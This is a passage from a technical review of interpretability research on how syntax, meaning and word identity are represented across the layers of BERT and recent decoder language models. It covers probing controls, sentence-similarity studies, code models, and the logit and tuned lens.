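On the real data, equalising the lengths changed some gaps between tasks considerably and reversed others. One gap grew by 1.24 layers, an increase of more than fiftyfold, so it must have been close to zero originally. Another shrank by 86%, from about 0.85 layers to 0.12.

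Finally, Slobodkin and colleagues allowed each task any mix of lengths and found that 196 rankings could result. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so changing the lengths can produce only about 4% of the rankings, and some pairs of tasks keep the same order under every mix. Many of the 196 also require test data unlike ordinary text. The figure is a good reason to distrust an exact ranking from a single dataset, but it does not mean the order is arbitrary.

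Context length is also only a rough measure of how much context a label needs. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity "toronto" has a context length of one, but a reader needs the surrounding words to recognise it as a team. For a nine-token name, the probe receives the vectors of all nine tokens, while for a dependency nine tokens long it receives only the vectors of the two end tokens. Examples in the same bin may therefore require quite different processing by the model.

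Correcting for length raises a further difficulty. Links between a pronoun and a name often cross more words than links between a verb and its subject. If this is why BERT resolves coreference in later layers, length explains the ordering, but the ordering still holds in ordinary text. It is also not obvious why distance should require more layers, since an attention head can reach any token in one step. The reason may be that longer links have more competing words in between, as in the agreement sentences where intervening nouns of the opposite number caused errors in Jawahar and colleagues' classifier.

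### Position, training and chance

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the probes of Tenney and colleagues and of Jawahar and colleagues. They concluded that a pipeline-like separation of BERT's layers lacks conclusive empirical support. Their own probe, GridLoc, accounts for token position, training round and random seed as well as layer.

The choice of token, the number of training rounds and the random seed could each affect which layer seems best. Jawahar and colleagues' results, for instance, come from one special token and might differ at another position. A probe goes through its training data several times, and could learn easy cues from one layer before it learns to use another. The random seed sets the probe's starting weights. If two probes for the same task favour different layers only because their starting weights differ,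 then a difference of one or two layers between tasks is weak evidence that the model handles one before the other.

Using GridLoc, Niu and colleagues found other regularities stronger than the division by layer. They still think BERT's structure is linguistically grounded, but doubt that depth is the best way to explain it. Their criticism applies most to small differences, such as those between Jawahar and colleagues' syntactic and semantic tasks, and less to broad trends that recur across models and datasets.

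Penn later co-wrote the probe-free study by Liu and colleagues, which supports early syntax and late semantics. The correlation between their vector-length measure and whether a word is a function word (like "the") or a content word (like "dog") was as high as 0.8 in early layers and declined in deeper ones. This supports early syntax better than late semantics, because a decline in the correlation does not by itself show that semantic processing has begun.

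### What a probe can learn by itself

If a probe labels nearly every word correctly, the model may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task from simpler information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the second possibility. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the usual set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Curie" might always be a preposition, for example, and "from" always a plural noun. Because the tags are random, there is no reason for a language model to represent them, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

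They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, three probes gave these results:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones, so most of its extra capacity is useful for memorising words. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off units during training, did not help, leaving selectivity at 4.1. For dependencies, the control task gave each word a fixed rule, attaching it always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on these arbitrary attachments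 and 92.3% on real dependencies.

A powerful probe can also assemble a property from separate clues. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined one sign that the word was plural with another that it was a proper noun. The linear probe made this mistake much less often, so the plural proper noun category may have come from the nonlinear probe rather than from ELMo.

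If researchers use the same kind of probe on every layer, the probe's capacity can't create an order of layers by itself, but it can when words are easier to recognise in some layers than in others. On ELMo, the linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy, one of the original reasons for placing syntax in the lower layers, may therefore reflect easier access to the words. The evidence from dependencies is stronger, because a comparably simple probe was 5.2 points more accurate at the first layer and almost equally selective at both.

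Control tasks also have problems. They give each word a single label, whereas in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones, which would have made it the least selective probe tested. Other experiments in the same paper indicated that it was the most selective. A probe's success on random tags depends partly on how well the model's vectors identify each word, so it doesn't measure the probe's ability alone.

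An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels together with a description of the probe. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags should require more bits than one that uses a simple pattern in the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that, unlike control tasks, this method does not require probe settings to be chosen carefully.

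### Information beyond the embeddings

Hewitt and Liang left open what happens to the parts of a property that the word alone does not reveal. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answered this by always giving the probe the word's embedding as well. If $B$ is the embedding, $\phi$ the vector from the layer under test and $\mathbf{0}$ a vector of zeros, they compute

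$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance. Suppose a layer contained part-of-speech information only for ambiguous words such as "play". An ordinary probe would score badly there, because most words are unambiguous and the layer would say nothing about them. The conditional method credits the layer with exactly what it adds.

In ELMo, the usual comparison shows 0.20 bits more part-of-speech information in the first layer than in the embeddings, and 0.16 bits more in the second. With the conditional method, the figures are 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers halves. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder closely related to BERT. The usual comparison shows part-of-speech information declining in its later layers. The conditional results show that this decline affects information already present in the embeddings,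 while information derived from context remains readable much deeper. The differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the results for named entities and sentiment did not change.

Syntax therefore appears concentrated in lower layers partly because word identity is gradually lost across layers. This affects studies that compare single layers more than it affects Tenney and colleagues' expected layer. Their cumulative probes always had access to the embeddings, so losing that information in a higher layer did not lower the probes' scores.

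### Reconstructing a vector from linguistic properties

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual direction of probing, using an encoding probe that predicts the model's vector for a token from the token's linguistic properties. For BERT-base, the syntactic inputs include the part of speech, the dependency label, the depth of the parse tree, the word's depth within it, the word's position and the sentence length. The lexical input is a word vector that doesn't change with context.

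The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Its error is the share of the variance in BERT's vectors that it fails to explain:

$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ the total variation. The researchers then remove one set of inputs and fit the regression again. To take invented figures, suppose the unexplained share is 0.40 with both sets, 0.45 without syntax and 0.60 without the lexical vectors. Syntax then accounts for 0.05 that the words can't supply, and the words for 0.20 that syntax can't supply.

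Ordinary probes don't allow this comparison because accuracies on different tasks have no common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. Yet phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity to reconstructing the model's vectors. A probe can easily detect a property that makes up a small part of a vector.

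In BERT, removing the lexical vectors increased the error more than removing the syntactic properties did. But removing the syntactic properties also increased it, which suggests that BERT's readable syntax is not just a by-product of word identity. This is useful evidence on the point that control tasks raised, but the syntactic properties include word position and sentence length, which BERT could represent without any grammar, so syntax proper may contribute less than it appears to.

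Shen and colleagues also warn that a set's contribution depends on its size and richness, so the advantage of the lexical vectors should be interpreted cautiously. Those vectors represent both the form and the meaning of words, and the BERT experiment includes no semantic roles or coreference. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether syntax is present in BERT's layers, but not about whether it comes before meaning.

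### What remains of the order

These studies show that the average order of tasks across layers does not imply a pipeline in which a label's kind, syntactic or semantic, determines its layer. The exact ranking of tasks is not a fixed property of BERT, since length alone can reverse the order of a syntactic task and a semantic one, and small differences between individual layers may come from word identity.

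Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the tendency for some tasks to come later than others, and part of it grew stronger when they binned examples by context length. With lengths matched, dependencies still came before entities, as in Tenney and colleagues' abstract, and constituents before semantic roles. Differences in context length, as they measure it, therefore can't explain either result. Other features of the examples might, such as word frequency or the number of plausible answers a sentence offers. One would have to rule these out too before attributing the order to syntax and meaning as such.

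### English and BERT

Tenney and colleagues called their study exploratory and said further work was needed to find out whether the trends hold beyond BERT. Much of the later work also used BERT. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 on syntax in transformer language models, excluding encoder-decoder models.

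| Feature of the literature | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles that test English only | 69% |
| Articles that include English | 91% |
| Results that come from BERT | 30% |
| Results that come from BERT or its variants | 58% |
| Articles that compare encoders with decoders | 13% |
| Articles that use only observational methods | 81% |

The middle layers were the most common finding in the 56 probing studies that identified where syntax is most readable. This is more consistent with Hewitt and Manning's parse trees, which were clearest about 60% of the way up BERT, than with the claim that lower layers capture syntax. But the studies usually describe a peak, with syntactic information also present in other layers, and Graichen and colleagues note that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" varies from study to study. So many of the results come from BERT and its variants that their agreement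 is also weaker evidence than agreement across unrelated models would be.

Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Publication bias may account for some of this, since researchers are less likely to publish failures. A successful probe is also a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction. Success rates were similar for different kinds of syntax, but the models' performance varied. On a standard English test in which a model should prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair, median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena closer to meaning, such as which noun a reflexive pronoun can refer to.

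The review covers syntax, so it has no comparable count of where semantic information peaks. It also can't settle whether decoders resemble BERT, because few articles compare the two. One result suggests they may differ. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that He and colleagues (2024) found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, with a distribution that varies with the complexity of the sentence.

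## Sentence representations across the layers of recent language models

Most of the layer results that Graichen and colleagues reviewed came from BERT and its variants. Several groups have since measured how recent decoders represent text at each layer. Some train probes, as the earlier studies did. Others look for the layers where whole sentences with the same grammar, or the same meaning, have similar vectors. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses this second method on DeepSeek-V3, an open decoder with 671 billion parameters.

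### Sentences matched by grammar or by meaning

The researchers had chatbots write 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words that follow 96 sequences of part-of-speech tags. Each sentence has a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of tags but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they paired about 2,000 sentences with English paraphrases that have a different structure. "We must carefully observe the rules" is paired with "The rules must be followed with care". Chatbots also translated the sentences into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and proficient speakers checked at least 50 translations in each language.

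The researchers combined the vectors of a sentence's last few tokens either by joining them end to end (concatenation), which preserves their order, or by averaging them, which loses it. They used the last six tokens to compare syntax and the last three to compare meaning.

Their similarity measure never compares a sentence directly with its twin. For each original sentence, it finds the nearest other original and checks whether the twins of these two sentences are also close to each other. Let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in the first set, where 1 is the nearest, and let $r^B_{ij}$ be the same rank for their twins. For $N$ pairs,

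$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

Each sum has $N$ terms, so if the average rank is $\bar r$, the similarity is $1 - 2\bar r/N$. Unrelated sets have an average rank near $N/2$ and a similarity near 0, and sets whose nearest neighbours match have a similarity near 1. With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, so the nearest neighbour in one set is, on average, among the closest 15% in the other.

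To isolate the grammar of a sentence, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same tag sequence, giving the syntactic centroid, $S$. The different meanings of these sentences should roughly cancel out, leaving what they have in common. The semantic centroid is the average over the original sentence's six translations, which share a meaning but differ in words and grammar. It excludes the original sentence and its English paraphrase.

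They then removed the part of a sentence vector $X$ that lies along the centroid:

$$X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

If $X = (3,4)$ and $S = (1,0)$, then $X \cdot S = 3$ and $|S|^2 = 1$, so the formula subtracts $(3,0)$ and leaves $(0,4)$. The removed part is 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length of $X$. The researchers used this share to measure how much of a sentence vector each centroid captures.

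Subtracting the whole centroid instead could make sentences look more alike than they are. If two sentences contain almost nothing of a certain vector, subtracting it from both gives them something in common. The researchers demonstrated this by subtracting the whole vector of a Spanish translation from English paraphrases, which made the paraphrases much more similar.

### Grammar at every layer, meaning after the first few

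Syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 with concatenated tokens, and lower but still above 0.4 with averaged tokens. Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers and highest in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Translations had much the same profile, so shared English words can't explain the rise. These results support the usual claim that semantics emerges later than syntax, but they don't show syntactic information declining as semantic information increases.

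The model can produce the high syntactic similarity in the first layers without parsing the sentences. Acevedo and colleagues point out that sentences with the same part-of-speech tags can have different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the eating, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. They checked examples of every tag sequence and found that each tends to correspond to one structure. Even so, two sentences with the same tags can have similar representations without the model having worked out that structure, since they have the same number of words and the same word classes in the same places.

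A word's part of speech can usually be recovered from the word alone. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B, a decoder from Meta. The probes identified parts of speech with 88% accuracy from the embeddings and 92% from layer 30, near the top. Concatenated embeddings therefore contain most of the part-of-speech sequence before any attention is applied, so syntactic similarity should be high at the first layer.

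Another, fairly trivial explanation for the low similarity of paraphrases in the early layers is that the comparison uses only the last three tokens. In the example about rules, one sentence ends with "observe the rules" and the other with "followed with care". The vectors for these words are unlikely to be similar until attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Acevedo and colleagues found essentially the same result when they repeated the test with six tokens on the sentences that were long enough.

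They also tested two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. The syntactic results were very similar in all three models. Semantic similarity always peaked at an intermediate layer, but in Gemma3-12b the peak came much earlier, and similarity then dipped to its lowest value in that model. The other two models have no such dip, and the study doesn't explain it.

The centroids' shares of the sentence vectors follow the same general pattern. In DeepSeek-V3, the syntactic share was larger than the semantic share in the initial layers but smaller in the central layers. Together, the two accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the central layers. The rest may include syntax and meaning that an average can't capture, as well as other information.

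The syntactic and semantic shares also developed at different times in training. In Pythia-6.9b, an older decoder with public training checkpoints, the syntactic centroids captured up to about half of the squared length very early in training. The semantic share grew later, mainly in the central layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the middle layers of a smaller Pythia model changed the most during training, while its earliest layers stabilized early.

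### Removing grammar or meaning

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether the model stores syntax and meaning separately by removing the centroids for one and measuring the effect on the other. They found a partial, one-sided separation. Removing the semantic centroids barely changed the similarity of syntax twins, and removing centroids taken from unrelated sentences had a comparable effect. Removing the syntactic centroids clearly lowered the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers, though much less than removing the semantic centroids did.

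They suggest that grammar survives when meaning is removed because the sentence's structure remains. But removing grammar may also remove information that the meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. In "The dog chased the cat", that position determines who did the chasing.

The researchers ran two more tests on the same vectors. In the first, a linear classifier had to identify which of the 96 tag sequences a sentence followed. The second measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three candidates most similar to the original sentence. The table gives each model's best result over all layers, in percent.

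| Model | Test | Nothing removed | Semantic centroid removed | Syntactic centroid removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tag sequence | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase | 85 | 66 | 90 |
| Qwen2-7b | Tag sequence | 82 | 82 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7b | Paraphrase | 91 | 66 | 92 |
| Gemma3-12b | Tag sequence | 86 | 86 | 1 |
| Gemma3-12b | Paraphrase | 55 | 42 | 64 |

Here the separation works in both directions. Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly or moderately easier to find in all three models. This may be because grammar is a distraction in the task. The correct paraphrase has a different structure from the original, and some wrong candidates may have a structure similar to the original's.

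The two measures of meaning therefore give conflicting results on the effect of removing syntax. One possible reason is that chatbots paraphrase sentences of the same form in similar ways, for instance by turning actives into passives. Paraphrases of sentences with the same tag sequence would then tend to have similar grammar. The neighbour measure would count some of this similarity as shared meaning, and removing the syntactic centroids would reduce it. The study doesn't test this explanation.

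Acevedo and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the view, associated with Noam Chomsky, that syntax is an autonomous part of language. The evidence that syntax and meaning are at least partly separable is good, because it recurs in three models. The evidence that meaning depends on syntax but not the reverse is weaker, because it appears with only one of the two measures. The control for the syntactic centroids is also less clear in the middle layers, where removing the centroid of an unrelated tag sequence had an unusually strong effect with concatenated tokens. The researchers do not explain this effect.

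### Words, word endings and word classes

Sentence vectors combine many properties. To track narrower ones, Li and Subramani (*Model Internal Sleuthing*, 2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to decoders with 8 billion parameters. They distinguished a word's lexeme, which "walk" and "walked" share, from its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share.

Inflection was readable at every layer, and in English the accuracy of linear probes stayed between roughly 90% and 100%. Accuracy was similar in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and slightly lower in Turkish. The lexeme became harder to read in deeper layers. In English, probe accuracy for the lexeme began between 80% and 100% and fell most in encoders and less in large decoders. In Turkish, it fell from 95% to 25%.

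Following Hewitt and Liang, the researchers also trained each probe on random labels and subtracted that accuracy from its score on the real labels. Inflection still scored 0.4 to 0.6, which suggests that the probes found a real grammatical pattern. The lexeme scored close to zero, partly because predicting a lexeme mostly means recognising a word and recalling its label, which is also how a probe learns random labels. Li and Subramani also note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so the fall in lexeme accuracy may partly reflect a harder task.

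These results are hard to reconcile with a simple shift from grammar to meaning across layers, at least for inflection. Information about word identity declines instead, as Hewitt and colleagues found in RoBERTa. That decline may help explain why paraphrases grow more similar, since vectors that depend less on exact words can be closer for differently worded sentences. But neither study tested whether the decline causes the increase in similarity.

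Inflection is also a very basic part of syntax, and a model could detect it from a word's ending without analysing the sentence. Other grammatical properties might show a different pattern across the layers. Li and Subramani cite He and colleagues' study of GPT-2 as finding syntactic structure in the first third of the layers. The same study reportedly found grammatical features throughout the model. The two findings are compatible if the information appears early and remains readable in later layers.

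Bondielli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, a late layer, into 131,072 features. No single feature corresponded to "noun" or "verb", but 498 features together identified parts of speech almost as well as the full set. Closed classes such as determiners needed fewer features than open classes such as nouns. The researchers caution that this difference may only reflect vocabulary, because features for individual words can cover a class that contains only a few words. They examined only one layer, so the results show that word classes persist near the top of the model but not how their representation changes across the layers below.

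Even models trained specifically to represent meaning retain information about parts of speech. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that average a sentence's token vectors into a single vector. These models had been trained to judge whether sentences are similar or follow from one another. In one of them, a linear probe identified parts of speech from the token vectors with 89% accuracy.

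### Which layers make useful sentence vectors

Skean and colleagues tested the output vectors of each layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, a design that processes text without attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

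This comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers, because a model has many of them and only one last layer, so the best intermediate layer may score higher partly by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gains or why the best layers were so often near the middle. But these tasks only roughly measure how well a layer represents meaning, since its representations could work very well for sorting news stories by topic without encoding who did what to whom.

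The geometry of the vectors also changes around the middle layers, but studies describe the change in apparently opposite ways. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a central phase of high intrinsic dimensionality in five models. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies. They report that this phase contains the first full linguistic abstraction of the input and the first vectors that transfer well to other tasks. Vectors from this phase in one model could also predict those in another. Models in which the phase began earlier were better at predicting text.

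Skean and colleagues, by contrast, found that the middle layers of Pythia compress the text. They measured how evenly the vectors of the tokens in one text spread over different directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the $k$-th principal direction, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0.69 when two directions have equal shares and 0.33 when their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, stayed high in BERT, and changed little in Mamba.

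High dimensionality and low entropy can occur together. A few directions may account for most of the vectors' length, which lowers the entropy, while the vectors still vary in many smaller ways. This may be relevant here, because Li and Subramani found a sharp collapse onto a few directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The collapse coincided with extremely large values in individual coordinates. These values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed around 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, which are also decoders, compressed more gradually.

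The dip in Pythia may therefore have more to do with these outliers than with a summary of the text's meaning. It is also uncertain whether the dip separates decoders from encoders in general, as Skean and colleagues suggest, since other decoders compress without a sharp collapse. The researchers measured the better performance of intermediate layers directly on the tasks, so that finding doesn't depend on what causes the dip.

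To find out whether the training task matters, Skean and colleagues also tested image models. Four that don't predict an image piece by piece performed best at or near the last layer. A fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image much as a decoder predicts the next token, and its best layers were in the middle. This suggests that predicting the next item pushes the most useful information away from the end of the network. It can't be the only cause, because BERT doesn't predict the next token and its last layer wasn't the best either.

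### Syntax and function in program code

Program code allows a cleaner separation of form and meaning, because running two programs can show whether they do the same thing. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used this to study Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64 layers).

To measure meaning, they compared each function with a copy that had random strings for variable names, keeping only copies that still passed the original tests. They also compared functions that solve the same problem in different programming languages. For both comparisons, they averaged each function's token vectors at each layer and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. To measure syntax, they trained a linear probe to predict each token's place in the syntax tree, such as whether it belongs to a loop or a function definition.

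The probe identified syntax most accurately in the earliest layers. Its accuracy fell to its lowest point around layer 9 in the Llama model and layer 36 in the Qwen model, then rose again towards the final layers. Semantic similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of the Llama model and layers 31 to 43 of the Qwen model. Yin and colleagues call these bands "concept layers" and suggest that the models convert code into a form that depends little on the programming language, then return to a particular language to write valid code.

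Syntax becomes more readable again near the top layers, which is the clearest difference from the usual claim about layers. This fits the earlier finding that features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are specific to one human language near the beginning and end of the model. It also shows that syntax can be most readable in the early layers and still be present in later ones.

High accuracy in the first layers may reflect the token's identity more than any parsing, since the place of a token such as "for" in the syntax tree can largely be predicted from the token alone. High cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without the similarity between unrelated functions for comparison, because a few very large coordinates can make all of a layer's vectors point in nearly the same direction. Acevedo and colleagues limited this problem by clipping extreme values and using ranks, and their similarity measure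 fell to about zero for randomly paired sentences.

The dip in syntax also does not appear in Li and Subramani's results for inflection or in the similarity of syntax twins. Code may differ from ordinary language here, but the studies also measured different things. A position in a syntax tree depends on the surrounding structure, whereas an inflection or a part of speech usually belongs to a single word.

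### Central or higher layers

In decoders, similarity in meaning is strongest in layers better described as "central" than "higher", if "higher" includes the last layer. The final layers prepare a particular next token, and two sentences with the same meaning may continue with different words. But "central" is more precise than the evidence supports. The concept layers begin about a quarter of the way up one of the two code models and almost halfway up the other. The semantic peak in Gemma3-12b comes much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3, where paraphrases remain similar until almost the last layer. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review, describes a study of multilingual models in which correlations between languages increased until about three quarters of the way up, which would ordinarily be called a higher layer.

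It is more accurate to say that similarity in meaning becomes strong after the first layers and weakens before the output, and that the layer where it peaks depends on the model. Encoders partly share this pattern, since BERT's last layer was not its best either. But only one of Jawahar and colleagues' semantic tasks peaked in a later layer than the syntactic ones, so the order of syntax and meaning is much less clear in BERT than in the paraphrase results for DeepSeek-V3.

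The apparent order of syntax and semantics across layers depends as much on the measure as on the model. Similarity between sentence vectors depends on the properties that take up most of the vector, but Shen and colleagues showed that a trained probe can detect a property that takes up very little of it. Inflection can therefore remain easy to detect in layers where meaning affects similarity more. A probe would find grammar at every layer, while a comparison of vectors would show a shift towards meaning, and the two results would be compatible.

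These experiments also test a narrower kind of meaning than the usual claim implies. Paraphrases and translations, like the labels of the classical pipeline, don't test world knowledge, because one can paraphrase a false sentence about where Curie came from as easily as a true one.

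## Output readouts and interventions: whether a layer's information is used

A layer can encode a sentence's grammar and meaning without either one affecting the model's prediction of the next token. Two kinds of experiment give better evidence of which information the model uses. Output readouts convert an intermediate vector into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, to see which tokens already score highest. Interventions change the vector and run the remaining layers, so any difference in the output must come from the change.

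### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding, normally used only after the last layer, to a vector from an earlier layer, such as the one at "from" in "Marie Curie said she came from". The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that GPT-2's readouts move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the method omits. If $u^{(k)}$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, the final logits are

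$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(x^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u^{(k)}\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{(\ell)}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is the prediction the model would make if every layer above $\ell$ were missing. The method needs no training, so it can't learn a task by itself as a probe can. If "Poland" scores above "Norway" at layer 10, the first ten layers were enough to produce that preference in a form the output matrix can decode.

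A failed readout is much harder to interpret, because the layer may represent the information in a direction the unembedding doesn't read. Suppose layer 10 represents Poland as the vector $(2,0)$, while the unembedding reads "Poland" along $(0,1)$ and "Norway" along $(0,-1)$. Both tokens then score 0, although the vector identifies the country. A later layer could turn $(2,0)$ into $(0,2)$, which would change the scores to 2 for "Poland" and −2 for "Norway".

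Some models seem to have this kind of mismatch. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, so the predicted word after "from" would be "from" again. The readouts also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, their average differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. Because the direction of many changes between readouts is therefore predictable, Belrose and colleagues warn against interpreting the sequence as a model revising its prediction in response to evidence.

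### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. First, later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so the unembedding has adapted to a constant that the logit lens leaves out. Second, layers represent information in different coordinates. In Pythia-12B, the pattern of variation in the residual stream drifts further from its earlier form with every layer, even without the few coordinates with extreme values.

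The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix and a constant vector for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(A_\ell\, x^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big)$$

In the example above, the matrix $\begin{bmatrix} 0&-1\\1&0 \end{bmatrix}$ would turn $(2,0)$ into $(0,2)$ and recover the right scores. Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

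In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and was less biased. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss, so the coordinates seem to change gradually from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's vectors the directions that most affected the lens, and doing so tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. The lens therefore uses some of the same information as the model.

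*LatentLens* (2026) tested the repair on language models that also take images as input, at the positions where image patches enter. The share of interpretable readouts rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of models and fell in the other three.

### Stopping before the last layer

In early-exit decoding, a model can skip the remaining layers once an intermediate readout matches the final prediction. This saves computation and also tests how much the top layers matter. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, let several open models stop at a layer whose readout was similar enough to the final output. They assumed that this similarity was known in advance, which is impossible in a real system, so the results are close to an upper limit. The table gives the share of layers that each model could skip while losing at most about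 five points of accuracy. The last column is their overall suitability score, which combines similarity with the share of layers skipped, averaged over all possible exits.

| Model | Skipped on knowledge questions (%) | Skipped on maths problems (%) | Early-exit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69 | 2.13 | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
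| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's OSS-20B | 7.26 | 4.48 | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues describe a decline from older to newer models in how many layers a model can skip. The Llama models fit this pattern, since similarity to the final output rises early and smoothly in Llama2-7B but only near the top in Llama3-8B. The Qwen models don't, and one of the newest models in the table can skip the most, though none of them can skip much.

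Wei and colleagues applied the unembedding without a tuned correction, so a layer may already have the answer in coordinates that only the last layers convert. Their results therefore don't show that these models process meaning mostly in the last few layers. Their analysis of Pythia-12B during training fits this explanation. Early in training, similarity to the final output rose almost linearly across the layers. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers, which had moved away from the output's format. In several decoders, sentences with the same meaning also have similar vectors in these middle layers.

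### Concepts on the way to an answer

The tuned lens can also give the wrong impression of order. It is trained to reproduce the final output, so it can respond to anything in an early vector that predicts the answer, including information the model has not yet used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that when a model reasons without writing out its steps, the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

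Their own method, the Jacobian lens, measures effects instead of correlations. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to a token's vector would change the final vectors at that token and all later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial x_t^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

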